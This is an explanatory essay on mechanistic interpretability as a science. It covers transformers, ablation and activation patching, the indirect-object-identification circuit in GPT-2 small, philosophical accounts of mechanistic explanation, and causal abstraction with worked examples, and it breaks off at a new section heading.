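# Mechanistic interpretability as a cumulative science: what counts as a theory of a neural network mechanism

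## What is being explained, and what does one finding look like?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour and work out how they do so. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Most results so far are case studies of one behaviour in one trained network.

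The term "mechanistic interpretability" dates from 2020, when Chris Olah used it in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. He wanted to distinguish the study of a network's inner workings from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an image classifier. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four meanings in use. The strictest requires causal evidence about what happens between input and output, while the loosest covers all interpretability research on AI. Only the strictest meaning commits a researcher to explaining a behaviour by a mechanism, which is a set of network parts whose operations and organisation together produce that behaviour.

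### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in whatever direction reduces the error on a set of examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the error measures how badly the network predicted the next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are fixed after training, but the activations, which are the intermediate results of the calculation, differ with every input. The calculation runs in layers, each working on the activations from the layer before. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody writes down the procedure that the finished weights carry out.

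Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but later layers can draw on anything that earlier layers have added. Leaving out a rescaling step (layer normalisation), the stream after layer $\ell$ is

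$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output is in.

The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel. Heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes three short vectors called the query, key and value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to produce attention weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at the query's position. Saying that a head "attends" to a token means only that it gives the token a large weight. Different matrices determine where a head takes information from and what it copies, so an analyst can study the two separately.

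The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each head's direct contribution to a logit is a separate term, apart from the final rescaling. This is a large part of why transformers can be analyzed component by component.

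### Features and circuits

A neuron is one of the numbers inside an MLP. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so a single neuron is often hard to interpret. Researchers therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. One popular explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition.

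A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first while leaving the first unchanged. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. The autoencoder converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer code $z$, and then converts the code back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d).$$

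Training rewards a close match between $\hat{h}$ and $h$ and penalises codes with many active entries. Each activation becomes a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and a researcher can look up which inputs activate a given feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that its features were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods, and linked the technique to the hope of one day listing every feature in a model. Researchers have since become somewhat less optimistic, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal part in the network's computation.

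A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. Depending on the study, the components can be features, single neurons, attention heads or whole layers. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) based the programme on three claims: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect those features, and similar features and circuits turn up in different models. The third claim, universality, is the one that would let findings about one model apply to others, but it is much harder to check than the other two.

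### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can see which activations accompany a behaviour by observing the network, but to find out what produces the behaviour, they have to intervene while the network runs and measure the effect. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" correctly with "Mary". Researchers can measure how an intervention affects this behaviour using the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of zero means the model gives the two names equal probability, and a difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$.

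In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to most other measures because it is unaffected by components that make every name more likely, and it detects partial effects that don't change the top answer. But the difference can grow either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

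Ablation is the simpler intervention. The researcher runs the network on a prompt, replaces the output of one component, lets the later layers run as usual, and compares the logit difference with that of an unmodified run. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which is crude because later layers may depend on the component's usual average output. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of reference set determines what the experiment removes.

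Activation patching takes the replacement from another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt above and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one chosen respect, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and record the logit difference. It should now favour "John".
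3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run.

The patching effect is the share of the lost logit difference that comes back:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value near 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a value near 1 means that patching this single component restored the behaviour. Repeating the third run for every head shows which heads matter for the difference between the two prompts. It does not reveal components that treat both prompts alike, such as those that make the model predict a name at all.

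Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks. The two directions can give different results. If a behaviour needs two components at once, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

In 2022 Wang, Variengien and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these tools on the sentence about Mary and John. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete such sentences with the name of the person who receives the object. The team generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random first names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)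 puts the model's accuracy at only about 80%, presumably because the right name there has to beat every other token as well.)

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. They sorted these 26 heads into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

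| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, steer the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
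| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Step in, for the most part, when the Name Movers are out of action |

The team worked backwards from the output. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component, so they devised path patching, which changes only what one head passes directly to a chosen receiver. They first ran the original sentence with one head's output replaced by its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, keeping all the other heads at their original outputs. They recorded the input this gave the receiver, then reran the original sentence with only that input changed. When the receiver was the logits, a few late heads stood out. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0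 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

A large effect does not show what a head does, so the team tested each class of heads separately. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To see whether these heads copy names in general, the team fed name tokens through each head's copying matrices alone and checked whether the same name came out among the top five logits. It did more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head, so the team called them "Name Movers". It is less clear why the model has Negative Name Movers, which do the reverse. The team guessed that they hedge the prediction and so limit the loss from confident mistakes.

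The S-Inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid, and in normal prompts the two go together. To separate them, the team built prompts that changed one signal without the other, for instance by swapping the order of the first two names, and patched in the heads' outputs from those prompts. The resulting logit difference was approximately $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where each variable is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. The heads therefore mostly pass on the position where "John" first occurred, rather than the name itself. With both signals inverted, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

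To the team's surprise, ablating all three Name Movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, and the team named them Backup Name Movers. They conjectured that these heads arose from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

### How good was the account?

Wang and colleagues also set three tests for the circuit as a whole, and many later studies adopted them. In these tests, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average logit difference when everything outside the named set is mean-ablated.

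Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score of 3.56.

A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing that the model uses. If a model does a job through two parallel circuits, an analyst who finds only one of them gets perfect faithfulness but misses the other. The test removes a set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the full model, and requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to stay small for every choice of $K$. There are far too many sets to try them all. The gap stayed small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that built $K$ head by head to maximize the gap pushed it to 3.09, or 87% of the model's entire score. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret them.

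Minimality requires that for each head there be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing the head along with $K$ gives a clearly different score from removing $K$ alone. All 26 heads passed at a threshold of 1% of the original score, but the sizes of their effects varied. With the other three S-Inhibition heads already removed, removing 8.10 cut the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. In the comparable test for the backup head 9.0, it fell from 0.45 to 0.41.

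The completeness failure is the most serious, and a comparison in the same paper makes it look worse. A naive circuit about half the size, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than that of the circuit the team defended. Removing heads at random showed much more readily that the naive circuit was incomplete, but the head-by-head search found gaps of similar size in both circuits. The defended circuit also covers only attention heads. The team left the MLPs running throughout, and when they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, so the MLPs contribute something essential that the account does not describe.

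The account led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. The team conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

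Finding the circuit also took skill. Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time, using a swapped name as the corruption and the logit difference as the measure. They detected only one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads, and concluded that recovering the full circuit takes path patching and extensive inspection by hand. Others have since disputed how stable the circuit is and have looked for it in other models.

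At best, the paper supports a mechanistic claim, meaning a statement that a given mechanism produces a given behaviour in a stated network. Here the claim is that particular attention heads, organised in a particular way, are mostly responsible for picking the right name in GPT-2 small on sentences from the paper's templates. This is much more than anyone could say about a language model a few years earlier, but it is very narrow. "Head 9.6" refers to nothing outside one set of trained weights, and GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. Wang and colleagues responded to this concern with an analogy to biology, where findings about a model organism often hold well beyond that species. But biologists can appeal to common descent when they apply a result from flies to mice, and networks from separate training runs have no common ancestor. Even if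 the circuit is right in every detail, it explains how one small model completes one kind of sentence, which leaves open what it teaches us about neural networks in general.

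## What makes an account of a network a mechanistic explanation?

Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small names a set of heads, assigns each one a role and describes how the roles fit together. Biologists often explain things this way. Since the 1990s a group of philosophers, the new mechanists, have studied cases from biology and neuroscience to work out what such an explanation must contain. The account meets their standards fairly well, though it has gaps. Several other popular kinds of result answer a different question.

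### Phenomenon, parts, operations and organisation

In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting and a finishing condition. In 2005 William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) quotes both definitions and adds that later authors dropped the requirements of regularity and function, so a mechanism may work only once or serve no purpose. The remaining elements are a phenomenon, the parts responsible for it, what those parts do, and how they are organised.

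A mechanistic explanation starts with the phenomenon because the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. A cell has mechanisms only for particular activities, such as making proteins or dividing, and the same is true of a network. Wang's 26 heads are a proposed mechanism for choosing between two names, and some of them may also contribute to quite different behaviours. Specifying the phenomenon requires careful study of behaviour, which is one reason why Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the usual contrast between "mechanistic" and "behavioural" research. They want researchers to map edge cases and patterns of failure, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. Wang ran a test of this kind with prompts that repeated both names.

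A mechanism's parts are organised, which distinguishes it from an aggregate, whose properties are simply the sum of its parts' properties. A transformer's heads interact, although the transformer can look like an aggregate because the heads' direct contributions to a logit add up. For example, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Mover heads attend, so a ranking of heads by direct contribution would miss them.

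Darden distinguished two ways a description of a mechanism can be incomplete. A mechanism schema is abstract, like "DNA → RNA → protein", and a biologist can fill in the details for a particular gene. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet, often covered by a black box or a filler word such as "activate" or "inhibitor". "Find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other" is a schema, and Wang and colleagues filled it in with particular heads. Their account as a whole is still a sketch, because it does not explain the essential work the MLPs do. "S-Inhibition" would also have been a filler word if the team had not gone on to find out what those heads pass along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against drawing the line between schemas and sketches too sharply, since completeness and abstraction both come in degrees.

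A description of a mechanism can be complete and still be false. A how-possibly account describes parts and operations that could produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually account describes the ones that do, to whatever accuracy the purpose requires. For example, one account of the S-Inhibition heads was that they pass on the repeated name, and another was that they pass on its position. Both were how-possibly accounts until Wang and colleagues separated the two signals, because agreement with the model's output on ordinary prompts could not show which was right.

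### Which components belong to the mechanism?

Any system has many more components than a given behaviour needs. In 2007 Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for picking out the ones that matter. A component belongs to the mechanism for a system's behaviour if

1. the component lies inside the system;
2. some ideal intervention on the component's activity changes the behaviour;
3. some ideal intervention on the behaviour changes the component's activity.

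An ideal intervention changes its target without directly changing anything else that could affect the result. In a neural network the first condition is trivial, and ablation and patching test the second. To test the third, a researcher can compare what the component does on prompts that call for the behaviour and on prompts that don't. The third condition is useful because ablating a component can ruin a behaviour even when the component has no specific role in it. If every prediction depends on some component, ablating it will spoil name-picking along with everything else, but the component may do exactly the same thing whether or not there is a name to pick.

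The test is meant only as a sufficient condition, and Craver discussed parts that seem relevant but fail it. The Name Movers are nearly an example, since they contribute much to the model's performance in a normal run, but removing them barely reduces it.

Critics found a deeper problem in the third condition. A system's behaviour consists of what its parts do, so nobody can intervene on the behaviour while leaving the parts alone. Many philosophers concluded that mutual manipulability is good evidence for parthood but not a definition of it. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich responded in 2021 by defining a component as a causal intermediary between the mechanism's input and its output. This definition fits transformers well, because every head's output comes after the prompt and before the logits, and activation patching tests whether some of the prompt's effect passes through it. But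 nearly every head might count as a component, since most will carry some tiny effect. The analyst therefore has to choose a cut-off, as Wang and colleagues did with their 1% threshold.

### What laws, correlations and functions leave out

The new mechanists reacted against the covering-law model of Carl Hempel and others, in which an explanation is an argument with a law of nature among its premises. This model counts some arguments as explanations when they don't explain anything. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. The laws of optics let someone calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow as easily as the reverse, though the shadow doesn't explain the height. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the example of a metal rod that expands when heated. The law "All metals expand when heated"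 covers the case, but the mechanism is that the atoms vibrate more and their average spacing grows.

They also contrast mechanistic explanation with statistical and functional explanation. On the statistical view, $X$ explains $Y$ whenever $P(Y \mid X) \neq P(Y)$. By that standard, shark attacks would explain ice cream sales, even though hot weather probably drives both. A functional explanation gives the purpose of something, for example that the heart is there to pump blood, without describing its chambers, valves or muscle. Wang's guess that the Negative Name Movers hedge the model's predictions is functional in this sense, because it suggests why training might have produced such heads but doesn't explain how they come to attend to a name.

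Laws can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes etiological explanations, which cite earlier causes, from constitutive ones, which describe what goes on inside. "Someone heated it" is a good etiological explanation of why a balloon expanded, and "it trained on more text" can explain why one language model beats another. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for constitutive explanations.

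### At which level should the description sit?

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for an information-processing system. The computational level describes what the system computes and why that is appropriate, the algorithmic level describes its representations and the steps that transform them, and the implementation level describes how physical machinery carries out those steps.

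Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a neural network's matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them at the implementation level. Researchers already know this level. A full record of the arithmetic for one prompt proves that the network produces a particular output for that prompt, but it gives almost no understanding. The computational level is too coarse, because "output the name of the recipient" is equally true of a model that tracks repeated names and a model that tracks repeated positions.

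That leaves the algorithmic level, and each step must also have a location in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this requirement as explanatory faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation's intermediate states match the network's activations at each layer. Making that match precise is a separate formal problem. The faithfulness score in Wang's paper is weaker because it compares only final outputs. Marr's scheme fits slightly awkwardly here, because "head 9.9" refers to a component and "copies the name" refers to a step in an algorithm. A mechanistic explanation needs both, along with evidence that the component performs the step.

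### Four conditions and four kinds of result

The label "mechanistic" is a poor guide to whether a result meets this standard. Besides the technical meanings, Saphra and Wiegreffe identified a cultural one, in which the word marks membership of a particular research community. In that sense, two groups could run the same experiment and only one would be doing mechanistic interpretability. Williams and colleagues give the researchers who wrote the *Circuits* articles and their successors at Anthropic as examples of this community's members, but prefer a broader usage that includes earlier and parallel work on language and vision.

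Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it explains the outputs of the network itself, leaving aside the prompts, tools and sampling procedures that surround it in a product.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist. A story in which the aether pushes a pen off a desk has causes and steps, but there is no aether.
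- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the process from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real things but gives no steps.
- **Falsifiable:** the term gets no definition of its own, but in the usual sense some possible observation would count against the explanation.

Four common kinds of result show how much each condition matters. Two of them involve probes and scaling laws. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that describes how a model's error falls smoothly as its size, training data and computing power grow.

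| Result | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Saliency map | Yes | Depends on the method | No | Yes, once stated as a prediction |
| Circuit | Yes | Yes for the heads, less clearly for their roles | Partly | Yes |
| Scaling law | Loosely | Yes | No | Yes |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether a network represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property by patching in the wrong activations. A successful probe shows only that the first is met. Williams and colleagues describe a case where this mattered. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language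 model's activations, and presented this as extracting the model's beliefs. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that such probes generalised poorly, and that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour. Probing was a reasonable first step, but it didn't test the mechanism. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and intervened on the activations to test whether the model used them.

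Saliency maps show which parts of an input matter to a network's output, but not how the network uses them. Some are computed from the network's own calculations, while others come from a simple substitute model whose parts needn't correspond to anything in the network. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers found that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A saliency map would correctly highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

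The scaling law is the most open to refutation because it predicts a number for a model that nobody has trained yet, but it doesn't explain how any model works. Falsifiability therefore does little to distinguish mechanistic results from others, and the distinction depends almost entirely on the causal-mechanistic condition.

Taken literally, though, "without unexplained gaps" also rules out Wang's circuit, because its MLPs are unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate a close match between explanation and network with Neel Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a small network trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock face. They acknowledge that some other explanations match less closely layer by layer. It seems more sensible to treat the condition as a matter of degree and to say where the gaps are.

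The ontic condition is the hardest to check. Head 9.9 exists, but calling it a "Name Mover" is an interpretation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if an account correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer and the effects of intervening on them, it would be close to a miracle for the account to be badly wrong. This argument is persuasive where such tests exist, but few accounts have passed them at every layer, and a wrong account can pass an easy test.

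### Borrowing from the life sciences

Kästner and Crook doubt that simply collecting results from tools such as probes and saliency maps is enough to supply a mechanism. Each tool picks up one kind of information, much as an EEG records the brain's electrical activity but not its structure, and collecting the results doesn't show how they fit together. They recommend studying a trained network as biologists study an organism, through a coordinated programme in which researchers split a behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition), assign these to parts of the network (localisation), manipulate the parts and revise their hypotheses. Researchers may also rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

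Their main case is the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues. The researchers generated images that maximised the activation of individual neurons, and used these to sort the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families. They then traced the weights backwards from the curve detectors and found that simple edge filters combined into lines and early curves, which combined into full curves. To test whether the neurons were instead detecting a few specific curved objects, the team tried synthetic curves and found that the responses didn't depend on colour or fill. One of the researchers also set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. The circuit involves about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in a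 few sentences.

Kästner and Crook consider the rebuilding a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. That may overstate what the rebuilding shows alone. A hand-built network that behaves like the original shows that the algorithm could do the job, which is a how-possibly result, but a network that detected curves in another way might have responded similarly. The case for a how-actually account, in which the original network does use this algorithm, depends on both the hand-built network and the tracing of the original weights. This supports their broader point, since neither method would have been enough without the other.

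Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, reconstructs the same study in similar terms. He adds that saliency methods may not give complete mechanistic explanations but can help researchers break image recognition into simpler steps. He also addresses the worry that a neural network may not be a mechanism at all, because it is an abstract specification that a computer simulates through matrix operations, and strict mechanists want structural detail down to the physical machine.

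Rabiza replies that an account of a network can count as a mechanism sketch that deliberately omits the hardware. He adds that even a Turing machine, a purely mathematical computer, has parts with functions whose organised activity explains what it computes. In Darden's terms, "schema" might fit better, since engineers could fill in the hardware details. In practice, omitting the hardware matters little for most questions about behaviour, because the same weights carry out essentially the same computation on different chips, and patching a head has the same effect. Hardware would matter for questions about speed.

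### Can a distributed computation be divided into parts?

A more serious objection is that networks may not divide into parts the way organisms do. Training can spread information over many neurons and need not put separate functions in separate places. Kästner and Crook accept that sub-functions may not line up with neurons or layers, but reply that a part can itself be spread out, like a circuit or a direction in activation space. They add that decomposability comes in degrees, so researchers can only find out how far a given network can be decomposed by trying. The new mechanists had already allowed for this by treating localisation as a useful working assumption that scientists sometimes have to abandon.

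This keeps the idea of parts but makes it very permissive. If any direction in activation space may count as a part, an analyst can divide almost any network somehow. So it matters whether the proposed parts can be changed one at a time without altering how the others work, a property that the philosopher James Woodward and others call modularity. The circuit in GPT-2 small is modular in the sense that ablating the Name Movers leaves every other head applying the same function to its input. It is less modular in the roles the heads play, because the backup heads compensate for the ablation, and a description of what each head does in normal runs is then no longer accurate.

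Kästner and Crook think the evidence strongly suggests that modern networks are decomposable enough for the approach to be useful. The curve detectors support this, but they are probably an easy case. A person would have thought to look for edges and curves in an image classifier, and a language model's handling of irony or legal argument may not divide so neatly.

### How much detail is enough?

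According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver and David Kaplan hold that a mechanistic explanation needs some details but that adding more doesn't always improve it. Some critics accuse mechanists of believing that it does. In Craver and Kaplan's view, a model that gives inputs and outputs without any internal causal structure redescribes the phenomenon without explaining it constitutively. Beyond that minimum, only relevant details matter. A complete account would include all the relevant parts, activities and organisation and nothing else, but Craver and Kaplan treat this as a standard for comparison, and an account can fall well short of it and still explain.

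Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. The question arises in practice with sparse autoencoders, because changing their settings changes the number of features, and one feature may split into several. Many researchers see this splitting as a sign that the method hasn't yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where a neuron's firing is a simple operation in one mechanism and a complicated product of ion channels in another, and neither description is more real. On their view, the best decomposition depends on whether someone wants to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

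Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, since someone who needs a safety guarantee needs a more precise account than someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour. But they also believe that a trained network contains a unique ideal explanation for researchers to uncover, which is hard to reconcile with the pluralism of Williams and colleagues.

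The practical disagreement is smaller than this suggests. A researcher's goals can reasonably determine whether to treat legal language as one feature or twenty, but they don't affect whether patching head 9.9 lowers the logit difference. A coarse account and a fine account of the same circuit can both be right, as long as the steps of the fine one group into the steps of the coarse one. If they predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong, whatever the researcher's goals.

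## When does an algorithm correctly describe what a network computes?

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether the steps of a detailed description can be grouped into the steps of a simpler one. Researchers use it to decide whether a short algorithm describes a network with thousands of activations. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it for general causal models in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks from 2021.

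### Intervening and translating

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher claims that it computes $S = a + b$ first and then adds $c$. This claim is a small causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for computing later ones from earlier ones. Here the variables are the three inputs, $S$ and the output. Another researcher might claim that the network computes $b + c$ first. Both algorithms give the same output for every input, so comparing inputs and outputs can't show which one the network uses. Their outputs differ only when someone sets the intermediate variable to a value that the inputs would not have produced.

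To compare an algorithm with the network, the researcher needs a map $\tau$. It takes the state of the network, which is all its activations in one run, and returns a value for every variable in the algorithm. Let $h$ be a state of the network. Let $\mathrm{do}_N$ be an intervention that overwrites some activations and recomputes everything that depends on them, and let $\mathrm{do}_A$ be the matching intervention on the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under $\tau$ if

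$$\tau(\mathrm{do}_N(h)) = \mathrm{do}_A(\tau(h))$$

for every state and every pair of matching interventions. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The map must also reach every possible state of the algorithm, so that no part of the algorithm lacks a counterpart in the network.

Researchers can't try every intervention, so they use only values that the network produces on some input. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the activations that supposedly hold $S$ from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. This is a form of activation patching in which researchers use the algorithm to predict exactly what the output should be.

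### A worked example

If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), the source value of $S$ is 9 and the base value of $c$ is 3, so the patched network should output 12. Without the patch, the network outputs 6 on the base input and 15 on the source input, so an output of 12 means that the patch changed the output without carrying over the whole source answer.

This trial does not show which sum the copied activations hold, though. If they held $b + c$, the prediction would be 1 + 11 = 12, and if they held $a + c$, it would be 10 + 2 = 12. Both match the prediction for $a + b$ because each source number is 3 more than its base number. The source (5, 7, 6) is a better choice because the predictions for $a + b$, $b + c$ and $a + c$ are then 15, 14 and 13.

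Researchers usually summarise many such trials by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of trials in which the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{trials where the patched output matches the prediction}}{\text{all trials}}.$$

Here are five invented trials, all patching the same activations.

| Base | Source | Prediction for $a+b$ | Prediction for $b+c$ | Network's output |
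|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (5, 7, 6) | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| (2, 0, 4) | (1, 3, 8) | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| (6, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 5) | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| (3, 3, 1) | (9, 8, 2) | 18 | 13 | 17 |

The hypothesis that these activations hold $a+b$ matches four of the five outputs, so its IIA is 80%. The $b+c$ hypothesis matches one, so its IIA is 20%. The miss in the last row might mean that the network stores large sums imprecisely or that it computes something close to $a+b$, and the score doesn't distinguish between these. IIA is also weaker than the definition it stands in for, which requires every variable to match, not just the final output.

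### Searching for the right directions

The example so far assumes that the researcher knows which activations hold $S$. The strictest version of causal abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern call constructive, gives each variable a separate set of neurons. But networks often spread a variable over neurons that also carry other information.

Suppose one layer of the adding network has two neurons with activations $h_1 = S + 2c$ and $h_2 = 2S - c$, and the next layer outputs $(3h_1 + h_2)/5$, which equals $S + c$. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives activations (9, 3), and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives (21, 12). Copying only the first neuron's activation produces 13.2, and copying only the second's produces 7.8. Neither output is 12, so someone who tested only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use $S$.

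A change of coordinates fixes this. The variables $S = (h_1 + 2h_2)/5$ and $c = (2h_1 - h_2)/5$ correspond to perpendicular directions. Setting $S$ to 9 and leaving $c$ at 3 gives activations (15, 15) and an output of 12.

Geiger and colleagues devised distributed alignment search to find such directions automatically. It uses a reversible function $\phi$, the alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates of the same number, some of which the researcher reserves for $S$. An interchange intervention then builds the patched activations as

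$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The researcher freezes the network and trains only $\phi$, by gradient descent, to make the patched network's output agree with the algorithm's prediction. A high IIA on new trials counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues allowed $\phi$ only to rotate the coordinates (or reflect them, in their code), so every variable had to lie along a set of directions, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require.

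### What happens if the map can be anything

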